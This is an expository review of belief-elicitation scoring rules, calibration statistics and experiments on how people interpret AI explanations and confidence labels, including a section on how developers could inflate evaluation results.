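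Hossain and Okui solve this problem in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009; revised version published in 2013) by paying people in chances of winning a single prize. After the person reports a probability, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is therefore one minus the squared error. Because the person either gets the prize or doesn't, they can't opt for a safer payment, and anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report what they believe. In their experiment, reports were closer to the true probability than under direct money payments. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each participant saw only one of the two rules.

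Explaining the scoring rule to participants can make their answers worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, such as eight in ten, and then asked how likely the red urn was, so the right answer was already on the screen. All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8. Some also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report, and 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% of reports from students who did not see these numbers. In a further group, who learned the numbers only gradually from feedback, the error rate started at the lower level and rose.

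When the chance was not 50%, more than half of the wrong reports from students who saw the numbers lay between the right answer and 50%. The payoffs help explain why. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Overall, their chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Several students remarked that reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is. Changing the formula would not make honesty more rewarding for every belief. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives a theorem that any other proper rule paying in chances of a fixed prize has a weaker incentive against small misreports for at least some beliefs.

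In a before-and-after test, a pull towards 50% could hide the effect the test is meant to measure. If an assistant raises people's real confidence from 60% to 90% but they shade the second report down to 80%, a third of the increase goes unreported. Danz and colleagues found something similar when they repeated an earlier study of gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see the details of the incentives, as in the original study, but the difference disappeared when they did.

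It is unclear how general the problem is. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards 50%, but it uses the original data, so it cannot show whether other experiments would find it. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, ran new experiments and found few errors on easy questions even when the incentives were displayed. For an urn with a 60% chance of red, 97% of individuals gave the right answer. Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen design mattered, since their participants typed a number and Danz and colleagues' students clicked on a slider. They also tried a payment rule under which someone who believes 60% does best to say 100%. About 90% of individuals still said 60%, which suggests that most people report simple probabilities honestly whatever the payment rule.

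Online studies may not need to pay participants for accuracy. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) reports no difference in average accuracy between incentive schemes and a flat fee when participants reported probabilities the experimenters had given them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the incentive schemes took more mental effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of that study, the binarized rule also led to larger errors than simply asking. These studies used probabilities that the experimenters knew, and paying for accuracy might matter more when people have to work out an answer.

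A sensible compromise is to tell people that honest answers give them the best chance of a bonus, and to keep the formula off the answer screen. Caplin and colleagues did roughly this, citing Danz and colleagues, and used a slider with no starting position to avoid suggesting an answer. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends having people type a number. He also recommends asking for the probability of a single event instead of a share, because a belief about a share covers many possible values, each with its own probability. The test should therefore ask how likely each statement is to be true rather than how many of ten answers the person got right. It should also draw the bonus question from both halves of the test. If only the second half pays, people have less reason to try in the first, and the improvement will look larger than it is.

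### Why a rating from 1 to 7 is not enough

A researcher who calculates Brier scores from ratings of 1 to 7 has to assume what probability each rating stands for, and that assumption can determine whether the score improves or worsens. Suppose a person gets six of ten answers right both before and after AI assistance, but rates their confidence in each answer 4 before and 6 after. If 1 means 50% and 7 means 100%, with equal steps between, their confidence has risen from 75% to 92% and their Brier score has worsened by 0.08. But a person who never feels very sure might mean 40% by 4 and 60% by 6, in which case the score has improved by 0.04.

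Converting each rating to a probability by using the share of answers that were right at that rating makes everyone perfectly calibrated by construction. Researchers could instead work out the conversion from the answers people gave before assistance and apply it to the answers they gave after it, if they assume that a rating of 6 means the same thing to people both times. They don't need a conversion to check whether people give higher ratings to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

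### How many questions and how many people

The number of questions a test needs depends on how much the change in score varies from one question to the next. When the person who gets six of ten right moves from 60% to 90% on everything, the squared error changes by −0.15 on each right answer and by +0.45 on each wrong one. The mean change is the 0.09 worked out earlier, and the standard deviation, which measures the variation, is

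√(0.6 × 0.24² + 0.4 × 0.36²) ≈ 0.29.

The standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. With ten questions it is 0.093, slightly more than the effect. With 40 questions it is about 0.046, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.18. The experimenter would need about 84 questions for this one person to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

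These figures assume that people answer the same questions both times. If the questions differ, luck in the two sets no longer cancels out, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to 0.40 and each set needs almost twice as many questions for the same precision.

Adding people helps less than it seems to, because they usually answer the same questions. If a question contains a trap, or the assistant gives the same wrong answer to everyone, a hundred people may make the same mistake. With P people and Q questions, the variance of the average change (the square of its standard error) is

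V(questions)/Q + V(people)/P + V(rest)/(P × Q),

where V(questions) is how much the average change varies between questions, V(people) is how much it varies between people, and V(rest) is the remaining variation. More people shrink the second and third terms but leave the first alone.

Suppose that half of the variance in the example comes from the questions, and that people do not differ on average. With 40 questions, going from one person to 100 reduces the standard error only from 0.046 to 0.033, and recruiting a million people would hardly reduce it further. An analyst who treated the 4,000 pairs of judgments as independent would report 0.005, about a seventh of the correct figure. With 160 questions and 100 people, the correct standard error would fall to 0.016. A control group that answers the same questions doesn't eliminate the error that comes from the choice of questions, because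 the assistant's mistakes affect only the people who see them.

The remedy is to write many questions and give each participant a random selection. Hegeman and colleagues drew each person's pictures from a bank of 300, and their analysis of accuracy allowed for differences between pictures as well as between people. Adding participants would be enough if the researcher cared only about the questions in the test, but the aim is usually to learn about other questions of the same kind.

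### Errors in measuring calibration

Siegert's simulations showed that the usual formula overestimates reliability, and the bias can be calculated. If a perfectly calibrated person makes N judgments, and n of them fall in a bin where the expected share of true statements is o, the observed share will differ from o by chance, with a variance of o(1 − o)/n. Reliability squares these gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling. Each bin has a weight of n/N, so it adds about o(1 − o)/N. Five bins with expected shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% add a total of 0.85/N. With 40 judgments, this person's reliability would average about 0.021 instead of zero, which is nearly a quarter of the 0.09 in the running example.

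A person who gives every answer 60% uses only one bin, which adds just 0.006 to their calibration score. If an assistant taught that person to use all five bins correctly, their calibration would seem to get worse by 0.015. The total Brier score doesn't have this bias. Using the same bins and the same number of questions before and after reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The edges of the bins also matter, because people like round numbers and a report of 80% may fall exactly on an edge. Hegeman and colleagues calculated everything twice, putting such reports first in the lower bin and then in the upper one, and averaged the results.

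Another approach does without bins and fits a curve to all the judgments. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%. The linear-in-log-odds curve assumes that

log-odds that the statement is true = α × (log-odds of the reported probability) + β.

A perfectly calibrated person has α = 1 and β = 0. Reports are too extreme when α is between 0 and 1, and too cautious when it is above 1. A positive β means that reports are too low overall. Suppose the ten questions are statements to mark true or false, so that being 90% sure a statement is false means giving it a 10% chance of being true. After assistance, 60% of the statements given a 90% chance are true, as are 40% of those given a 10% chance. So α has fallen from 1 to 0.41/2.20, or about 0.18. In Hegeman and colleagues' experiment, α averaged about 0.28 in every group before people saw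 the AI. Ignoring the small β, cells they gave a 90% chance of being blasts were blasts about 65% of the time.

Unlike reliability, the curve shows the direction of the error, and it needs only two numbers instead of the five needed for five bins. But it assumes a particular shape, and since 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, the researcher has to replace them with something like 1% and 99%. As with the log score, the choice of replacement values can affect the result.

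Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) described a problem that affects both the bins and the curve. Random error in people's reports can make them look overconfident even if they have no tendency to be. Suppose a third of the statements have a 60% chance of being true, a third 70% and a third 80%. People know these chances, but their reports are exact, 10 points too high or 10 points too low, equally often. The reports of 90% all come from statements with an 80% chance, so people look overconfident there. The reports of 50% all come from statements with a 60% chance, so the fitted α is below 1 even though the average report is exactly right. Sorting such data by the true chance can give the opposite impression. A statement that is certain to be true can only receive a report that is correct or too low, so people look underconfident about it.

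An assistant could appear to change people's overconfidence when it only changed how consistent their reports were. Inconsistency worsens the Brier score (random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points add 0.01), but the total doesn't show how much comes from inconsistency and how much from overconfidence. Asking some questions twice in the same phase helps to separate the two. Hegeman and colleagues repeated 40 pictures in the final test to measure how consistent people were.

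A related mistake is to select the people who were most overconfident before assistance and report how much they improved. Some of them had been unlucky with the first set of questions, so they would look less overconfident on a fresh set even without help. The experimenter has to select people from the control group by the same rule and subtract their improvement.

Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard–easy effect. Part of it may come from random error of the kind just described. It also appears whenever confidence changes less than difficulty does. Someone who says 75% to everything is overconfident by 15 points on a set where they get 60% right, and underconfident by 15 points on a set where they get 90% right. So if the questions in the second test are harder than those in the first, overconfidence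 rises even without an assistant. And if an assistant raises accuracy from 60% to 75% while confidence stays at 75%, overconfidence disappears, although the person may have learned nothing about when to be sure. Reporting results separately for easy and hard questions makes these effects easier to spot.

### Missing answers and dropout

People may skip the questions they find hardest, which improves their score. Suppose that after assistance someone gives 90% to six right answers and leaves blank the four they would have got wrong. The score on the six is 0.01, which looks almost perfect. Counting each blank as 50% gives 0.106. Greenberg notes that answering 50% is a natural way to skip a yes-or-no question, so an experimenter can require a number for every question and tell people to enter 50% if they have no idea. Caplin and colleagues gave people 60 seconds for each face and no chance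 of a bonus if they ran out of time on the question that counted. This happened on only 275 of 117,120 occasions. They dropped those cases, which were too few to matter much.

Participants leaving altogether is a more serious problem, especially if more leave one group than the other. If people who find an assistant confusing give up, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is. Researchers should report how many people left each group and calculate how much their missing scores could have changed the result. Suppose a tenth of the assisted group left after the first half, with an average score of 0.24, and the average score of those who stayed worsened by 0.09. The leavers' average score in the second half would have been between 0 and 1, so the whole group's average would have worsened by between 0.057 and 0.157. The conclusion that scores got worse holds across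 this range, but it might not with a smaller effect or more leavers.

### How a developer could flatter the result

A developer that tests its own assistant could choose easy questions. Suppose users alone get 80% right with 70% confidence, and with the assistant get 95% right with 97% confidence. Their Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.05. If the same users are also 97% confident on hard questions but get only 60% right, their score on those questions is 0.38. Leaving the hard questions out hides this result, even with a proper score, because the score covers only the questions in the test. An outsider needs to choose the questions, or the developer has to show that they resemble what users ask.

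The assistant could also hedge so much that users answer 50% for every statement. If half of the statements are true, calibration error and overconfidence both fall to zero. A proper score penalises this, but sometimes only slightly. For someone who was right 60% of the time and said so, the score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25. For someone who was right 60% of the time but claimed 90%, it improves from 0.33 to 0.25, even though the assistant has given them no information and their answers no longer reflect what they knew. The loss appears as a drop in resolution, from 0.01 to 0 for a fixed set of statements. An experimenter can guard against this by telling another control group that people are usually too sure of themselves. If the assistant improves scores no more than this warning does, it has not given its users any useful information.

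Exaggerating certainty is riskier for the developer, although a large enough gain in accuracy can hide the exaggeration. A proper score does not correct for a control group that had too little time, participants chosen because they know unusually little, or blank answers that the developer excluded. It also does not stop a developer from calculating several scores and publishing the best one. Announcing the questions, the exclusions and the main score in advance makes this harder. Hegeman and colleagues registered most of their analyses before the experiment and labelled the one they added later as exploratory.

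## Experiments on what people infer from an AI's explanations and stated confidence

An assistant's effect on people's confidence depends partly on how likely people think its answers are to be right. Some experiments examine only how people judge that likelihood.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) is the most detailed of these experiments. It compares people's estimates with models' internal confidence.

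A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to one, and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Short-answer questions have no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

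GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. Each of 301 people then judged 40 answers by reading the model's explanation, but not its numerical confidence, and stating the probability that the answer was right. Of these people, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read explanations in nine different styles.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with ECE and discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. In the ten-question case, someone who says 90% to everything has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Someone who gives 100% to the right answers and 75% to the wrong ones has an AUC of 1. The person who learned which answers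 to doubt, giving 80% to five and 40% to the other five, scores 0.71. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration.

| Model | Whose confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
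| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap (the difference in ECE) was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but people reading the explanations did little better than chance, at about 0.59 to 0.60. This difference in AUC is the discrimination gap. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers to doubt that people did not get from the explanations.

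The calibration gap for GPT-4o mini was only 0.02, but the model's errors and people's errors differed in direction. The model was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions. On a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence, it scored 0.008 and people scored 0.084.

The choice of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence evenly from low to high, which left out many easy ones. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the selected ones, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident by 22 percentage points. The selection cannot explain the whole calibration gap, because people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full and the selected sets.

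### Longer explanations and less certain wording

The nine styles combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones had a median of 34. The third length was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Each question appeared about equally often in every style, whatever the model's actual confidence.

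People were more confident when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident in those with only a bare statement. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Both figures are lower than those for default explanations, probably because people responded to wording that had nothing to do with how sure the model was.

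Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it argues. In one of GPT-3.5's short explanations, the model first doubted A, which was the right answer, then declared that the answer was D. Readers could have doubted that explanation because of its argument as well as its tone. The bare statements avoid this problem because they give no reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound more confident than the models are. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

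### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to "I am not sure", a developer could make the model write it when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea using judgments they had already collected. For GPT-3.5, a rule assigned "not sure" to answers with a model confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" to the rest. They kept a judgment only if the participant had happened to see the wording the rule called for.

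In the judgments that remained, both gaps were narrower for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error was lower than the model's. The researchers repeated the experiment with 81 more people and the two older models, this time having each model rewrite its default explanation in a more certain or less certain tone. The results were similar.

Every participant saw some answers that were worded as certain even though the model's confidence was low, so the experiments did not test an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who saw only matched wording might have learned to give it more weight. The researchers also chose the cut-offs of 65% and 75% because these gave good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

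Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after judging the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right and the model got 52%. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers to doubt helps little if people don't know a better answer and cannot look one up.

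Participants gave no probabilities before seeing the AI's answer, so the study shows how people misread the AI but not how it changed their judgments. A participant who gave the model's answer an 80% chance of being correct might have started at 80% or at 25%. The assistance may well have improved people's answers while leaving them overconfident, since earlier researchers found that people without specialist knowledge got about 35% of such exam questions right on their own.

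### Newer models and other kinds of explanation

The three models in the study are old, and matching wording to confidence only helps if the confidence is informative. Recent tests of models show mixed results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Of 167 wrong answers from six companies' models, 72% had a stated confidence of at least 80%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on questions about images, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 60 for the worst. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored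 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models state higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's, which worsens their calibration.

Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to warn people about most of its errors without also casting doubt on many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, about average for published results. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

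Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a more recent model, DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. High-school graduates judged whether its answers to eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems were right. Four of the answers were right. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

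| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures do not support this, because people who saw a trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose, though by much more for right ones. People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments for and against, but each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so chance alone could easily produce the difference between 54% and 47%.

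A small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, similar to the effect of length. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61% to 63%. They were predicting the model's behaviour rather than judging whether it was right.

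Explanations can help when they give people something to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about data and can cite the steps of analysis behind each claim. With these citations, people rated correct statements as more accurate and incorrect statements as less accurate than without any explanation. Showing the computer code instead also raised ratings of correct statements, but the citations were better at helping people recognize incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's explanations in the earlier study gave readers who didn't know the subject nothing similar to check.

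### Hedged, plain and emphatic wording

Wu and colleagues had 304 participants rate their belief in 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100%, read a response from an AI, and rate their belief again. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "might", high-confidence ones contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither.

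Plainly worded responses moved people furthest towards the AI's position, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. People were also more likely to change sides after a plain response than after a hedged one, but not clearly more likely to after an emphatic one. More detail increased both the shift and the chance of changing sides. People who were surer at the start moved less.

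This seems to conflict with the finding of Steyvers and colleagues that more certain wording always led to higher confidence, but the two studies used different middle levels. Theirs, "I am somewhat sure", is a hedge, while the one here contained no expression of certainty. Both results are consistent with people treating a plain statement as confident, trusting it less when the AI adds a hedge, and trusting it little more when the AI adds emphasis.

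The AI in this experiment was always right about the factual claims, so any shift towards it improved a person's judgment. Accuracy on these claims rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment shows that detail is persuasive, as length was in the earlier study, but not whether detail persuades people equally well of false claims. The researchers left out ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always right about these claims, this rule tended to remove people who had resisted it. On the other hand, the second scale showed each person's first answer, which may have discouraged some people from changing it. People also misread which side the AI had taken in about 10% of all trials.

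The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese, which offset the effect of the extra hedging. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain replies even more than on emphatic ones, which agrees with the results on plain wording above.

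They estimated the harm by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded replies by how often such replies were wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 66% × 11%, or about 7%, in English and 79% × 15%, or about 12%, in Japanese. They call the result "overreliance risk", but nobody in the experiment saw a complete answer, and the error rates come from exam questions instead of the geography questions. Accepting a reply that is right 85% of the time also isn't necessarily overreliance, since that depends on how much effort it takes to look up the answer and how serious a mistake would be.

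### Confidence shown as a label

Developers can also display confidence separately from the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a scripted chatbot conversation about a plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most of the screenshots indicated high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the reply. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, even though one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day.

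Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages in different ways, which may partly explain the small effect. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, as the chatbot's designers presumably intend. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had checked its answer.

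The effect was much larger in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026), in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles alone and then reconsidered each one after seeing an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label was helpful (high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven where it was misleading. When right answers came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected the correction more often than they accepted it.

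Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but a single answer cannot be either. A perfectly calibrated AI can be right on 30% of its low-confidence answers, and some of those right answers would fall into their "miscalibrated" set. They varied something closer to discrimination. Participants saw both kinds of label in the same session and had no way to know which to trust, so the result shows what happens when people take labels at face value. It does not compare a calibrated AI with an uncalibrated one. The two sets also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, which may explain some of the difference.

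The difference in design may explain why labels mattered so much more here than in the screenshots. People who see many answers can compare a "high" with a "low", but someone who sees a single label can't. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could also compare labels, and wording had a strong effect there too. The puzzle-solvers also needed the help, since people in a pilot study got only about 26% right on their own.

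### Learning to correct for an AI's confidence

People who use the same assistant for a long time might learn to discount its exaggerations. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, people watched coloured dots move for a second and saw which colour an AI claimed had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

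The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its stated confidence differed. In one group, it was as likely to be right as wrong when it stated 50% confidence. That point was about 75% for an overconfident AI and about 25% for an underconfident one. In the fourth group, the scale was reversed, so the AI was right more often when its stated confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
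|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for an overconfident or underconfident AI, measured against the accuracy of about 97% that a perfect judge would have reached. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed scale was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

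To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a linear-in-log-odds curve to how people read the AI's confidence:

log-odds that the person thinks the AI is right = b + w × (log-odds of the AI's stated confidence).

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the difference between what the person expected and what happened. At the start, b averaged about 0.6, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. With the overconfident AI, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to nearly 3, which means people had become more sceptical of the AI in general but more responsive to differences in its confidence. Those who failed to learn the reversed scale ended with w near zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence.

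These results are compatible with those of the puzzle experiment because the conditions differed. The puzzle-solvers saw a mix of helpful and misleading labels, so they had no consistent error to correct. The people watching dots saw an AI whose confidence was wrong in the same way every time, and they received feedback after every answer. They also had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than in the first study, where the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.78. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is when someone asks an assistant a question.

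Their participants also judged the AI only as right or wrong. To measure calibration, the researchers compared how often the AI was right at each confidence level with how often people said it was. If the AI is right on 80% of its answers at one confidence level and people sensibly accept all of them, this method records an error of 20 points, even if every person thinks the chance is 80%. The experiment shows that people can learn when to accept an AI's answer, but it doesn't show that they learn how likely the answer is to be right.

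## Decision experiments that record answers and confidence ratings

In decision experiments, people commit to their own answers instead of only judging an AI's, and they rate how sure they are, usually from 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. These ratings are not probabilities, but in one experiment the gap between confidence and accuracy is so wide that the meaning of the scale hardly matters.

### Advice that was nearly always wrong

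Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether having an answer available makes people less willing to admit ignorance. They needed advice that was not worth following, so they asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, which the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gets wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions and could leave any of them blank or write "I don't know".

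In Study 1a, people could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. In Study 1b, anyone who asked therefore saw one of three recorded answers to the question, chosen at random. Studies 2 to 4 also used the recorded answers. In these studies, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Those in Study 3 gave no rating but were reminded of the payment each time, and those in Study 4 saw the advice whether or not they wanted it.

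| Study | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55% of all questions without the AI to 89% with it. About half of the increase corresponds to questions that people without the AI declined to answer, and the other half to questions that they got right. So the advice both filled gaps in people's knowledge with wrong answers and displaced right answers that they knew or could have guessed.

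People seem to have copied most of the AI's answers. Two of the 18 recorded answers, green for the turtle and white for a football team's kit, were acceptable under the researchers' marking scheme, so someone who copied every answer would have got about 11% right. Unpaid participants with the AI got between 7% and 11%.

Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3), and with the AI they got more answers right in all three studies. Marcoccia and colleagues write at one point that payment helped when the AI was unavailable, but their figures for Studies 3 and 4 show the reverse. They predicted that the AI would weaken payment's effect on declining questions, but found no sign of this. In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised the share of questions declined by people with the AI by about six points,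 but they still declined a far smaller share than people without the AI.

Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, paid participants without the AI rated their confidence at 38 on average but still answered 79% of the questions, so either they did not apply the rule strictly or their ratings were not literal probabilities of being right. Paid participants with the AI gave an average rating of 74, which would have justified answering if accurate. At the rates in the table, they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions under this rule, compared with 7 cents for people without the AI.

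Asking for confidence may have changed how people answered. With neither AI nor payment, people declined 17% of questions in Study 2, which asked for confidence, and between 32% and 44% in the studies that did not. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess. This is plausible, because someone who can write "green" and rate it 10 out of 100 has less need to write "I don't know". But these were separate studies, so other differences between the samples could also explain the gap. An experimenter who wants to measure both outcomes could ask a random half of the participants for confidence and check whether they decline less often.

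### A minimum for the calibration error

In Study 2, unpaid participants had an average confidence of 75.9 with the AI and 29.6 without it. Averages like these do not show how confidence varied from one answer to the next, but they do set a minimum for the reliability term of the Brier score. Reliability is a weighted average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. In the earlier notation,

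reliability = Σ (n/N)(f − o)² ≥ [Σ (n/N)(f − o)]² = (mean confidence − accuracy)².

With the AI, this gives (0.759 − 0.100)², or about 0.43. The true figure is higher if the gap varied across confidence levels.

The calculation requires both averages to cover the same answers, and here they may not. The 10% is a share of all six questions and counts declined questions as not right. Marcoccia and colleagues do not explain how they treated confidence ratings that followed "I don't know", and they left 13 of the 812 participants out of the confidence analysis because of missing ratings. This hardly matters for the results with the AI, because people declined only 1.4% of questions. Counting only answered questions raises accuracy from 10.0% to 10.1%, and the minimum stays between 0.43 and 0.45 under any reasonable treatment of the ratings.

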